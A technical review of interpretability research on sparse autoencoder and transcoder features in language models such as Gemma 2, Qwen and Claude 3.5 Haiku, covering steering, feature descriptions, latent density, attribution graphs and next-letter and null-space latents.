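Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested a related assumption about whole SAEs, that more interpretable ones are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each latent from passages that activate it and then predict which new passages would activate it. They measured steering with AxBench and gave each SAE an average score on both measures.

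The rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.298. Tau is 1 if two rankings order every pair the same way and −1 if they order every pair oppositely. Leaving ties aside, 0.298 means that the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs. Because the rankings use SAE averages, they don't show how closely interpretability and steering performance are related in single latents.

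The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs. Tau was 0.54 when about 50 of the 16,384 latents were active per token (0.3 per cent), −0.22 at 520 (3 per cent) and −0.05 at 820 (5 per cent). Each value comes from only 15 SAEs, and the last two are indistinguishable from zero.

Wang and colleagues also propose selecting latents without a token list. They amplify a latent and measure the change in −ln p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the change is −1.39. They keep latents with large changes in either direction. These could include broad latents that the output score would miss.

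| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52 per cent over selection by output score. That number is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. Measured against the output-score results, the gains are 41, 37 and 13 per cent. The researchers also tried several subsets and kept whichever steered best, which favours their method unless output-score selection was also allowed to keep the best of several subsets.

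After this selection, tau fell to 0.08, too small to distinguish from no link. Every SAE in the study came from a single layer near the middle of its model, so the results don't show whether the link between interpretability and steering changes near the output.

### Describing latents by their outputs

If activating text is an unreliable guide to a latent's effect, a description could be based on the effect instead. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compared three kinds of evidence from which a language model wrote short feature descriptions: the text that activates the feature most, the tokens with the highest and lowest direct logit effects, and the tokens whose logits change most when the feature is forced on.

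The feature descriptions were evaluated with two tests. In the input test, another model used the description to write sentences that should or should not activate the feature. In the output test, a judge used the description to pick the texts steered with the feature from three sets, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Descriptions based on activating text generally did better on the input test. In the output test for residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right set 49 per cent of the time with these descriptions, compared with 57 per cent for descriptions based on direct logit effects and 55 per cent for those based on measured logit changes. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, however, all three methods scored between 43 and 44 per cent. Combining the sources usually worked best on both tests.

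The descriptions based on direct logit effects captured steering behaviour poorly in early layers and gradually improved with depth, which fits Arad and colleagues' output scores. The best descriptions also did better for residual-stream latents (about 66 per cent) than for features of feed-forward layers (45 to 50 per cent), possibly because a single feed-forward layer changes the stream only a little.

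Gur-Arieh and colleagues then took input and output descriptions of 100 Gemma latents that had passed both tests and compared them by hand. In 41 per cent of cases the two were similar. In 23 per cent the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in another 23 per cent the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one latent is active on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Only 13 per cent had no clear relation. Many latents therefore have both a good input description and a good output description, even though few score high on both of Arad and colleagues' measures, which require literal overlap between tokens.

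### Weak activations and the odds between tokens

Steering strength matters so much because probabilities respond to logits exponentially. A latent's direct contribution to each logit is proportional to its activation, but the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is

P(A)/P(B) = exp(logit(A) − logit(B))

Suppose a final-layer latent raises the logit of token A but not of token B, and at its present activation it triples the ratio of A's probability to B's. The latent would multiply that ratio by 3⁵ = 243 at five times the activation, but by only 3^0.1, or about 1.12, at a tenth of the activation.

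Density counts all these activations equally. The table shows an invented latent, with activation 1 as the level that triples the ratio.

| Activation | Share of text tokens | Ratio of A to B multiplied by | Share of the latent's total logit change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.12 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 243 | 50% |

The latent is dense, being active on 12 per cent of tokens, but it at least doubles the ratio on only 2 per cent. Counting every weak activation as "on" can therefore overstate how often a late latent matters. Together, the weak activations still provide a fifth of the total logit change. A density measure that counted only activations above some minimum logit effect would separate the weak activations from those with a larger effect.

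The exponential rule applies to direct effects, so it is most useful in the last layers, though even there the final normalization dampens large activations. How much density overstates a latent's importance also depends on the SAE. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which most studies of Gemma 2 use, already exclude the weakest activations by setting any below a learned threshold to zero.

A density of zero can also mislead, because a latent that never activates in a sample of text is not necessarily dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents from Gemma 2 2B that were never active in a public sample of text and built prompts from their output tokens. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the residual-stream latents and 9 per cent of the feed-forward ones, though most successful prompts were just the start-of-text marker and one token, which is unlike typical text.

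### Activations outside the model's normal range

A forced activation may be far stronger than any the model produces. If a final-layer latent's strongest natural activation triples the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, ten times that activation would multiply the ratio by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, before normalization. Arad and colleagues steer with ten times the largest activation of *any* latent at that position, which can be more than ten times the steered latent's own maximum. A high output score shows how a decoder vector can change the prediction, but the latent may have a much smaller effect in ordinary text.

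Gur-Arieh and colleagues limited this problem by choosing strengths that changed the next-token distribution by a fixed KL divergence of 0.25 or 0.5. At a KL divergence of 1, the scores were similar but the text degenerated more, and they judged that it no longer reflected probable model behaviour.

The kind of effect can also change with strength, so testing a latent at only one strength can miss some of its effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered Qwen3-1.7B with a latent whose activating text suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5 per cent of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. Adding a steering vector about a third as long as the average residual vector replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers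 were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers were gone. Steering Gemma 2 2B with one of its latents produced a cleaner switch, from disclaimers to a collective "we".

The absence of an effect also does not prove that a latent has no role. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen could suppress any one of three Qwen latents without damaging the model's recipes, but suppressing all three together produced recipes full of placeholder words. Random directions of matched size rarely had this effect, but they reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, so any large perturbation does some damage.

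Steering also overrides a latent's density, which is how often it activates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues steered at every token position, as did Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, so a latent that normally activates once in a thousand tokens was on all the time. These experiments can test what such a latent writes, but only its activations on ordinary text can show how often the model uses it.

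## Features for saying a particular word, in a one-layer model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In a one-layer transformer, it is easy to measure both what a feed-forward feature writes and how often it is active, because no later layer comes between the feature and the unembedding. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on such a model and recorded how often each latent was active on ordinary text. The model has a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 neurons, and the dictionary they describe in most detail has 4,096 latents. These latents reconstruct the neurons' activations, so their effects pass through the neurons' output weights before reaching W_U.

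Bricken and colleagues could describe every latent in this model by both the text that activates it and the tokens it promotes. The two descriptions often resemble each other. A latent that activates on DNA sequences, for example, promotes tokens such as "AGT" and "GCC".

### A latent for Arabic script

One latent responds to text in Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active. The latter share is 25 per cent where the latent is barely active and 98 per cent where its activation exceeds 5.

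Bricken and colleagues do not state the latent's density, but it would be 0.13/0.81, or about 0.16 per cent (one token in 620), if the latent were active on every Arabic token. The true density must be lower, because the latent was inactive on several examples of the prefix "al-" (the Arabic "the"), where another latent was active instead. Many Arabic characters also take up two tokens, and the latent is usually active only on the last one.

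The latent has little effect on most tokens in the vocabulary. It strongly promotes a much smaller group that contains Arabic characters and tokens that often begin one. The latent therefore tends to respond to the end of one character and promote the start of the next. It activates on only a small share of text.

The SAE is not trained on the logits, so the match between the inputs that activate the latent and the tokens it promotes is good evidence that the model uses the latent. A clear pattern in the inputs alone would be weaker evidence, because when Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE, it still had latents for single tokens such as "file".

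They also removed the Arabic latent, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens but better at predicting a full stop, a character Arabic shares with other scripts. They then held the latent at its highest observed value after a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, and the model generated text that matched the latent's description.

No single neuron has the same function as the latent. The neuron whose activations correlate most with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and 27 neurons each have a weight of at least 0.1 in the latent's vector. Counts of prediction neurons, such as those for GPT-2, would miss a narrow feature that the model spreads over many neurons.

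### Side effects on unrelated tokens

Bricken and colleagues trained a second copy of the model from a different random seed and found a matching Arabic latent in it. The two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the vocabulary had a correlation of only 0.23. Both latents promote Arabic tokens but differ in their small effects on other tokens.

A more extreme case is a latent active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS One in citations such as "pone.0082392". It is active on 0.02 per cent of tokens and predicts the full stop that comes next. Its activations correlate at 0.98 with those of its counterpart in the other model, but their vocabulary effects correlate negatively. The full stop is the only token that both latents strongly promote.

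Bricken and colleagues attribute the small effects to interference. Because the rows of W_U can't all be perpendicular, a vector that raises one token's logit also moves others slightly. Two randomly oriented vectors in 128 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.09, compared with 0.025 in the 1,600 dimensions of the largest GPT-2. Removing a side effect on a token that is already very unlikely would barely reduce the training loss.

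Because of interference, a latent can change thousands of logits without helping the model, which complicates any measure of breadth that counts all tokens equally. Bricken and colleagues also used a measure that avoids this problem, multiplying the latent's activation at each position by its effect on the logit of the token that came next. By this measure, latents that were active on the same text in both models also tended to help predict the same tokens.

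### The density histogram

Bricken and colleagues plotted the latents' densities on a logarithmic scale to see how rare they are in general. In one SAE, the histogram has a peak near 10⁻⁷ and another near 10⁻⁵, which may obscure a third near 10⁻³. They call the latents around the right-hand peak the "high density cluster", but a latent with a density of 10⁻⁵ activates on only one token in 100,000, which is one ten-thousandth of the threshold for a dense latent.

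Almost all the latents in the right-hand cluster seemed interpretable, but almost none in the left-hand cluster did. Bricken and colleagues regard the left-hand cluster as an artefact of training the SAE. In the dictionary with the Arabic latent, 168 of the 4,096 latents were never active on 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups, 11 per cent of the dictionary, from further analysis.

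Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found that more than half of his latents had densities below 10⁻⁴. Nearly all of these had almost the same encoder vector, and 95 per cent of them were active on one input. The same direction appeared with other random seeds, so he suspected it reflected something in the model. A histogram counts such a direction once for every latent that shares it.

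The low densities are also partly due to the training method. The SAE's loss penalizes the sum of all activations, so a latent that is often active has to improve the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty it adds.

A larger dictionary can also make latents activate less often and in narrower contexts, without any change in the model. A single latent covers base64 in a dictionary of 512 latents, compared with three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. The smallest dictionary has a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which promotes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The dictionary with 16,384 latents has one version for machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and another for algebra and topology, which promotes "quotient" and "subgroup".

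### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

A one-layer model can't show whether such features are typical of late layers, because its only layer is also its first. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using the method from its companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025).

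The method replaces the model's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network whose sparsely active units Ameisen and colleagues call features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the outputs of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the logits of likely next tokens.

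Ameisen and colleagues label output features by the tokens they promote, so a "say Austin" feature raises the logit of "Austin". Several features often have a similar role in a prompt, so the researchers group them by hand.

Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate "say Austin". They also raise the logit of "Austin" directly, so they support the answer, though more weakly, even without the "say Austin" features. "Dallas" also has a direct positive connection to "Austin" that skips the intermediate step.

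Lindsey and colleagues chose the feature labels and groups before testing them in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not Texas. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital. Replacing the Texas features with California features produced "Sacramento".

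These tests are better evidence for the order of the steps than for the size of each effect. To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its original activation, not to zero. If a feature normally adds 2 to the logit of "Austin", setting it to zero lowers the logit by 2, but setting it to minus twice its activation lowers the logit by 6. Ameisen and colleagues often needed such strong interventions to change the output, probably because their features capture only part of the mechanism.

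The graph for the Dallas prompt doesn't show how deep in the model the "say Austin" features are, because Lindsey and colleagues arranged it by the length of the paths from the input. Ameisen and colleagues report that output features are common in late layers. In one of their examples, an 18-layer research model had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after an initial "N". The features for an A in the right position, for "DA" and for "DAG" were all in layer 13 or later.

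Depth means something slightly different for these features than for SAE latents. A cross-layer feature is assigned to the layer it reads from, although it may write to layers as late as the last one. In one example, a transcoder trained separately on each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, whereas the cross-layer version replaced them with features in layer 1. The two kinds of dictionary could therefore give different counts of late features for the same model.

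A feature for a word the model will produce later is also not necessarily an output-side feature. When Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break before the second line. Steering these features affected the rhyme only when applied at the line break. Separate "say rabbit" features promoted the word at the end of the second line.

Lindsey and colleagues report that in most prompts, paths run from input features through more abstract ones to output features, broadly as Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022. The method makes this result more likely, because each graph starts from the prompt's tokens and keeps what most influences the predicted token. They also chose which graphs to present. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe their cases as "existence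 proofs" from a biased sample. The cases show that a production model has features that promote a single word, but not how common such features are.

### Broad features behind a narrow answer

A model can predict a single token with the help of features that each promote many tokens. In arithmetic, for example, given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku uses some features that represent the sum's approximate size, about 92, and others that represent its last digit, 5. Together they favor 95.

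This combination is effective because the features' contributions to each logit add. In a simplified version, the possible answers are the numbers from 0 to 99, all equally likely at first. One feature raises the logits of the ten numbers from 88 to 97 by 5, and another does the same for the ten numbers that end in 5. Either feature alone gives 95 a probability of 9 per cent. Both together raise the logit of 95 by 10 and its probability to 89 per cent, because 95 is the only number in both sets.

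Haiku also has a narrower feature for sums ending in 95. Suppressing it spread the model's answers over a wide band of numbers, while suppressing the features that add a final 6 to a final 9 spread them over a range of about five. Ameisen and colleagues found that almost no feature represented the complete answer until the very last layers. In this task at least, narrow features appear late, but broader ones also affect the output directly.

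Arithmetic also exposed mistakes in labelling. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, because a 5 usually followed in the texts that activated it. They corrected the label by testing all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which showed that the feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. No such complete test exists for a feature that responds to ordinary prose, so it is harder to distinguish what the feature detects from what tends to come next.

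### Features for the same word in different contexts

A feature with a label like "say Austin" seems to be active in only some of the contexts where that word is likely to come next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each relevant feature was active on only some. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew.

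Splitting a feature can produce features with lower density but the same vocabulary concentration. Suppose a model has one feature that promotes "during" on 0.1 per cent of tokens, and a larger transcoder divides it into ten equally frequent features that are never active together. Each new feature has a density of 0.01 per cent, but all ten can still promote only "during". Together, they promote the word as often as the original feature did.

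Lindsey and colleagues also often found late-layer features that do the opposite of "say Austin": they are active just before a particular word but strongly lower its logit. One lowers the logit of "Austin" where it is the likely next token. Another lowers the logit of "rabbit" but raises those of "ra" and "bit", which are pieces of the same word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, as the suppression neurons in GPT-2 may do, but they don't know why the features are so common or why they are prominent only in late layers.

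### Whether the graphs leave out dense features

Output features in attribution graphs look sparse, even though the pruning procedure does not remove features for being dense. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes of a graph by their direct and indirect influence on the output and keep those that account for about 80 per cent of that influence, regardless of how often a feature is active on other text. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source PyPI package based on the method, also computes the effects of every feature with a nonzero activation. A dense feature can therefore appear in a graph if it has enough influence on the output for that prompt.

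Ameisen and colleagues report the average number of active features per token for the whole transcoder, not by layer. For Haiku, it is 235 out of 30 million, so the average feature is active on about 0.0008 per cent of tokens, or one in 128,000. For the 18-layer model, it is 88 out of 10 million, or about 0.0009 per cent.

Averages could be this low even if a group of features were dense. If 50 of Haiku's features were active on every token, they would make up more than a fifth of the 235 active features at each position but fewer than two in a million of all features, and the average density would be the same. These numbers therefore aren't enough to determine whether the late layers have dense features, or more of them than early layers.

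Other parts of the method do favour sparse and narrow features. The transcoder's training loss includes a penalty that grows with a feature's activation but levels off at high values. A strongly active feature therefore adds about the same penalty each time it is active, so one that is active on 30 per cent of tokens adds roughly 30,000 times as much as one that is active on 0.001 per cent. Training keeps the more frequent feature only if it improves the reconstruction by a similarly large amount. The Haiku transcoder also leaves a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent, which the graphs represent as uninterpretable error nodes.

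Lindsey and colleagues then simplify the graphs by hand. They mention that many active features have a basic role they call "boring". When the model solves an addition problem, for instance, many features only indicate that the text is about numbers or make a number more likely as the next token. These features affect many tokens and are probably active more often than a feature for one particular sum, but they rarely appear in the simplified diagrams.

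The graphs also hold the divisor in each normalization step fixed. This makes the effects of features additive, but it removes the mechanism by which entropy neurons change the model's confidence. A last-layer feature that wrote only into W_U's quasi-null space would have almost no connection to any token in the graph, so pruning would probably remove it, however often it was active.

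## Latents in the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so its late layers could contain a group of dense features. Sun and colleagues looked for such a group directly in Gemma 2 2B by counting the dense latents in every layer. They used the public Gemma Scope SAEs, one for the residual stream after each of the model's 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses the same SAEs, gives their total as 425,984 latents, or 16,384 per layer. The densities come from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents.

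### Dense latents from layer 0 to layer 25

Sun and colleagues plotted the share of latents in each layer with a density above 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They also used automated tests to sort the dense latents into classes.

| Layers | Number of dense latents | What many of them track |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Short-lived spikes just above 0.05 and 0.1 | Part of speech, position in the sentence or paragraph |
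| 5–23 | Stable at every threshold | Position in the text, the current topic |
| 24–25 | Rising | The model's confidence and, in layer 25, the next token's first letter |

The early spikes consist largely of latents that respond to parts of speech. Sun and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, where every word has a grammatical tag, and checked how well the tag predicts whether a latent is active. Narrow categories such as verbs were poor predictors. A broad group of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) predicted many dense latents in the early layers with an AUC of about 0.8. For a yes-or-no predictor, the AUC is the average of how often the word is in the group when the latent is active and how often it is outside the group when the latent is inactive, so guessing gives 0.5. These latents are input-side, and they are dense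 because meaningful words make up much of any text.

Other early latents track how far the current token is from the last full stop or line break. One in layer 5, for example, is active at the beginnings of sentences. Sun and colleagues point out that a model always needs this information, because predicting where a sentence ends requires tracking how long it has run.

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text, but what they respond to changes from one text to the next. In an article about a casino, one layer 12 latent was active on facts about the casino and its partner on the search for a buyer. In another article, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and used a language model to judge which of the two latents each continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs that steered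 best, the judge's answers were uncertain for 2 to 5 per cent of continuations when it was given examples from the same text, and for about 53 to 80 per cent when the examples came from other texts. The latents may work like slots for the current topic, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning too abstract for the judge to detect.

The dense latents near the output also occupy different directions from those in earlier layers. Sun and colleagues took the subspace spanned by each layer's latents with a density above 0.2 and computed the principal angles between every pair of these subspaces. The smallest principal angle is between the closest two directions, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already used, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left. Two adjoining walls of a room have principal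 angles of 0° (along the edge they share) and 90°.

The median angle is low within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, so each range has its own stable dense subspace. The median angle is large between the last few layers and every earlier layer. This means most of the earlier dense directions are gone, or at least no longer have latents above the cut-off. If the last layers had kept those directions and only added new ones, the old subspace would lie inside the new one and every angle would be zero.

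As a baseline, Sun and colleagues compared 100 random non-dense latents per layer and found angles near 90° for all pairs of layers. This confirms that the agreement between dense subspaces isn't due to chance. It doesn't show that non-dense latents change faster with depth than dense ones, because even if two layers had exactly the same 16,384 latents, two random samples of 100 would share fewer than one latent on average.

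The average number of latents active at a position equals the sum of all latents' densities, so an SAE that permits more active latents will tend to have more dense ones. Sun and colleagues counted dense latents at a single sparsity setting for each layer. If the settings for layers 24 and 25 were looser, that alone could produce some of the rise there, though it wouldn't explain why the dense latents in those layers do different things.

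### Latents for the first letter of the next token

One class of latents is dense only in layer 25. Sun and colleagues call them alphabet latents because they raise or lower the logits of tokens that share a first letter. Their test requires 90 of a latent's 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens to share a first character, ignoring leading spaces and case.

At layer 25, 114 latents pass, and 21 of them are dense. Those 21 are 20 per cent of the layer's dense latents, so the layer has about 105 dense latents in total (21/0.20). That is only 0.6 per cent of the dictionary, even though dense latents are most common at this layer. They account for a much larger share of the activity. Each has a density above 0.1, so on average more than ten of the 105 are active at each token.

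The other 93 next-letter latents, or 82 per cent, are not dense. Next-letter latents are still far more likely to be dense than the other latents in the layer, at 18 per cent compared with about 0.5 per cent.

Sun and colleagues list ten examples. The fourth column shows the share of the 100 most affected tokens that begin with the latent's first letter.

| Latent | Letters | Density | Share of top 100 | Some of the most affected tokens |
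|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15287 | R | 0.16 | 0.98 | " RI", " rb", "getR" |
| 30 | T | 0.16 | 0.99 | " TT", " TC", "tc" |
| 13531 | M | 0.15 | 0.97 | " MM", " m", "mM" |
| 1761 | D | 0.14 | 0.98 | " DD", " DS", "DP" |
| 4664 | C | 0.14 | 0.93 | "getC", " CC", "setC" |
| 7342 | I | 0.13 | 0.91 | "IB", "IC", "İ" |
| 2651 | U | 0.11 | 0.93 | " UA", "UU", " UF" |
| 357 | B, then R | 0.006 | 0.91 | " BR", "Bra", "br" |
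| 12114 | S, then L | 0.006 | 0.95 | " SL", "sl", " Slide" |
| 14857 | C, then U | 0.006 | 0.91 | " Cur", "CUR", " Kur" |

The single-letter latents are active on 11 to 16 per cent of tokens. The two-letter latents are active on 0.6 per cent and affect much smaller sets of vocabulary tokens. Density and vocabulary concentration are defined independently, but in this family the latents that affect more of the vocabulary also fire more often. Sun and colleagues attribute the different levels of detail to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one feature among several more specific latents, and suspect that the frequency of letter combinations determines where the splits occur.

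Some tokens don't fit a pure spelling rule. "getR" and "setC" are among the most affected tokens for R and C, but they fail the test because they start with G and S. Programmers form such names by joining "get" or "set" to a capitalized word, so the latent seems to pick up the first letter of the second word. " Kur" appears in the list for "cu", perhaps because it sounds like " Cur".

The test requires only a shared character, which need not be a letter, so a latent that promotes a hundred tokens beginning with an opening bracket would pass. It also accepts latents whose most suppressed tokens share a character, so the 114 include an unknown number that make a letter less likely.

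Earlier studies had found latents for the first letter of the *current* token, and Gemma's tied embeddings make it hard to distinguish the two kinds from the token lists. In the last layer, a direction that lines up with R tokens raises their logits either way, so the latent affects the output whatever it responds to. The densities also suggest that the latents do more than report the current letter. A latent that was active exactly on tokens starting with R would have a density equal to the share of such tokens, and R starts only a few per cent of English words, well short of 16 per cent. (T is less telling, because "the", "to" and "that" are so common.)

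The densities of the seven single-letter latents in the table add up to 0.99, so on average about one of them is active at any position. But tokens starting with R, T, M, D, C, I or U make up much less than 99 per cent of text, since the other 19 letters and punctuation are also common. If each latent promotes tokens starting with its letter, the latents must often be active when the next token doesn't start with that letter.

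Sun and colleagues suggest that the spikes in layers 0 to 4 come from random variation in SAE training, because they disappear at density thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3. The seven single-letter latents would also disappear at those thresholds, although they clearly affect the output. The part-of-speech latents may be just as genuine.

The listed next-letter latents can't account for the late change in the dense subspace in the main comparison, which excludes them by including only latents with densities above 0.2. Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with a cut-off of 0.1, which includes the next-letter latents, and found the same three clusters with less overlap overall. Something other than first letters must also explain the higher count in layer 24, where the next-letter latents are not yet dense.

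### Why a prediction can be active more often than what it predicts

An output-side latent for a set of tokens can be denser than an input-side latent for the same set. An input-side latent that perfectly detects the current token has a density equal to the set's base rate, the share of text tokens that belong to the set. An output-side latent, which predicts the next token, can be active wherever a member of the set is plausible, and a token is plausible in many more places than it occurs.

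How much more often depends on how likely the set has to be before the latent becomes active. Let p be the probability that the model gives the whole set at some position, and let b be the set's base rate. Two assumptions make the problem simple:

- The model is calibrated on average, so the mean of p over all positions equals b.
- The latent is active exactly where p exceeds a threshold t.

Wherever the latent is active, p is at least t. Those positions alone therefore contribute at least t × density to the mean of p, and the remaining positions can't contribute less than zero. So

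b ≥ t × density, which means density ≤ b / t

This is an instance of Markov's inequality. Because t is below 1, the limit is always higher than b, the density of the perfect input-side latent.

Suppose that 4 per cent of tokens begin with a certain letter. This base rate and the thresholds below are hypothetical, not measured in Gemma.

| Threshold t | Highest possible density of the output-side latent | Density of the perfect input-side latent |
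|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.044 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

A density of 0.15, typical of the single-letter latents, is possible only if the threshold is at most 0.04/0.15, or about 0.27. The latent would have to become active even when the model assigns the letter a probability well below one half.

Suppose that 400 of the 10,000 tokens in a sample begin with a given letter. At 1,500 positions, the model gives a 25 per cent probability that the next token begins with that letter, and at the other 8,500 it gives about 0.3 per cent. If these probabilities are accurate, 375 of the 400 tokens follow the 1,500 positions and 25 follow the rest. An output-side latent that fires when the probability exceeds 0.1 is active at 1,500 positions, while an input-side latent that fires on the tokens themselves is active at only 400. The output-side latent fires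 just before 94 per cent of the tokens that begin with the letter, but three quarters of the times it fires, the next token does not begin with the letter.

The gap closes when the model is certain. If it gave the letter a probability near 1 at 400 positions and near 0 everywhere else, both latents would have a density of 0.04. Text in Arabic script is close to this case because one Arabic character is usually followed by another, and the Arabic latent in the one-layer model was active at most slightly more often than Arabic tokens occur. First letters are less predictable. After "the", for example, a noun can start with almost any letter, so several letters can be fairly likely at once.

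The bound is only an upper limit, so an output-side latent can still fire less often than its twin, which happens when p rarely exceeds t. For example, a latent for a set of common but unpredictable tokens might almost never fire.

A real latent's activation depends on a linear projection of the residual stream, which resembles the average logit of its token set R more than the set's probability p. The probability also depends on every other token's logit. A latent might be active because the logits of R are slightly higher than usual, while another token's logit is so much higher that R has almost no probability. In that case, no threshold on p describes the latent, and its density could exceed the bound for any reasonable t. Suppressing latents don't fit the model at all, because a latent that lowers the logits of R may be active wherever R is unlikely, which is nearly everywhere.

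A proper test would compare the density of a latent that detects a set of tokens in the input with that of a latent that predicts the same set. Sun and colleagues did not do this, and they give no densities for latents that track the current token's first letter. They compared different kinds of dense latent at different depths, and found latents for parts of speech and positions in the early layers and for next letters in the last. Dense latents are therefore not limited to the output side. In both groups, they concern something common, either a large class of words in the text or a large class of plausible next tokens.

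### Latents that read from the weak directions of W_U

A larger share of the dense latents in layer 25 has little connection to particular tokens. Much of the residual stream's norm lies in the quasi-null space of W_U, the directions that W_U maps to nearly zero. Entropy neurons use this space to change the model's confidence through the final normalization. An SAE has to reconstruct the whole stream, so Sun and colleagues expected some latents to specialize in this space.

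Sun and colleagues gave each latent a score, α, based on how much of its encoder vector lies in the ten weakest directions of W_U. In layer 25, 99.6 per cent of latents score below 0.2, and they call the rest nullspace-aligned. Three quarters of the nullspace-aligned latents are dense, and these dense ones make up 40 per cent of the layer's dense latents. The layer has about 105 dense latents, so around 42 of them are nullspace-aligned, out of about 56 nullspace-aligned latents in total. The published percentages are only roughly consistent, since 0.4 per cent of the dictionary would be 66 latents. Only about one in a thousand non-dense latents is nullspace-aligned.

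The formula that Sun and colleagues print for the score does not match their description of it. They describe α as the fraction of the encoder vector's norm (its length) that lies in the weak directions. The printed formula is

α = (u₁ · w_enc + u₂ · w_enc + … + u₁₀ · w_enc) / ‖w_enc‖

where u₁ to u₁₀ are the ten weak directions. This adds up the vector's coordinates with their signs, so positive and negative ones can cancel. A share of the length would require squaring the coordinates, adding them and taking the square root. The table shows the difference for an encoder vector of length 1, with only two weak directions to keep it short.

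| Coordinates along the weak directions | Printed formula | Share of length | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 and −0.5 | −1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

All three vectors lie in the weak directions to the same extent, but the printed formula gives them very different scores. With ten directions, the score could reach 3.16, although a share cannot exceed 1. The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of sign, because a singular value decomposition can return either u or −u for each direction.

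Sun and colleagues almost certainly computed something other than the printed formula, which most likely contains a mistake. Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder vectors. The printed formula would give the two latents in a pair scores of opposite sign, so at most one of them could exceed 0.2. But in a later experiment, Sun and colleagues kept only one latent from each pair above 0.3, which makes sense only if both can score that high.

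How specialized a latent is at a given α depends on whether α is a share of the length or of the squared length. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so for a random vector the ten weak directions would contain about 7 per cent of the length and 0.4 per cent of the squared length. If α is a share of the length, as the wording suggests, a latent at the cut-off of 0.2 has only 4 per cent of its squared length in the weak directions and reads mostly from other directions. If α is a share of the squared length, the latent is much more specialized. Both definitions rank the latents identically, with dense latents overrepresented at the top.

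### Removing a null-space direction, with and without normalization

Nullspace-aligned latents are hard to interpret from either the text that activates them or the tokens they promote. The promoted tokens are mostly "under-trained", meaning that the model rarely or never saw them in training. This is expected of a direction that hardly affects ordinary tokens, since a token whose row of W_U is even slightly unusual could then rank highest.

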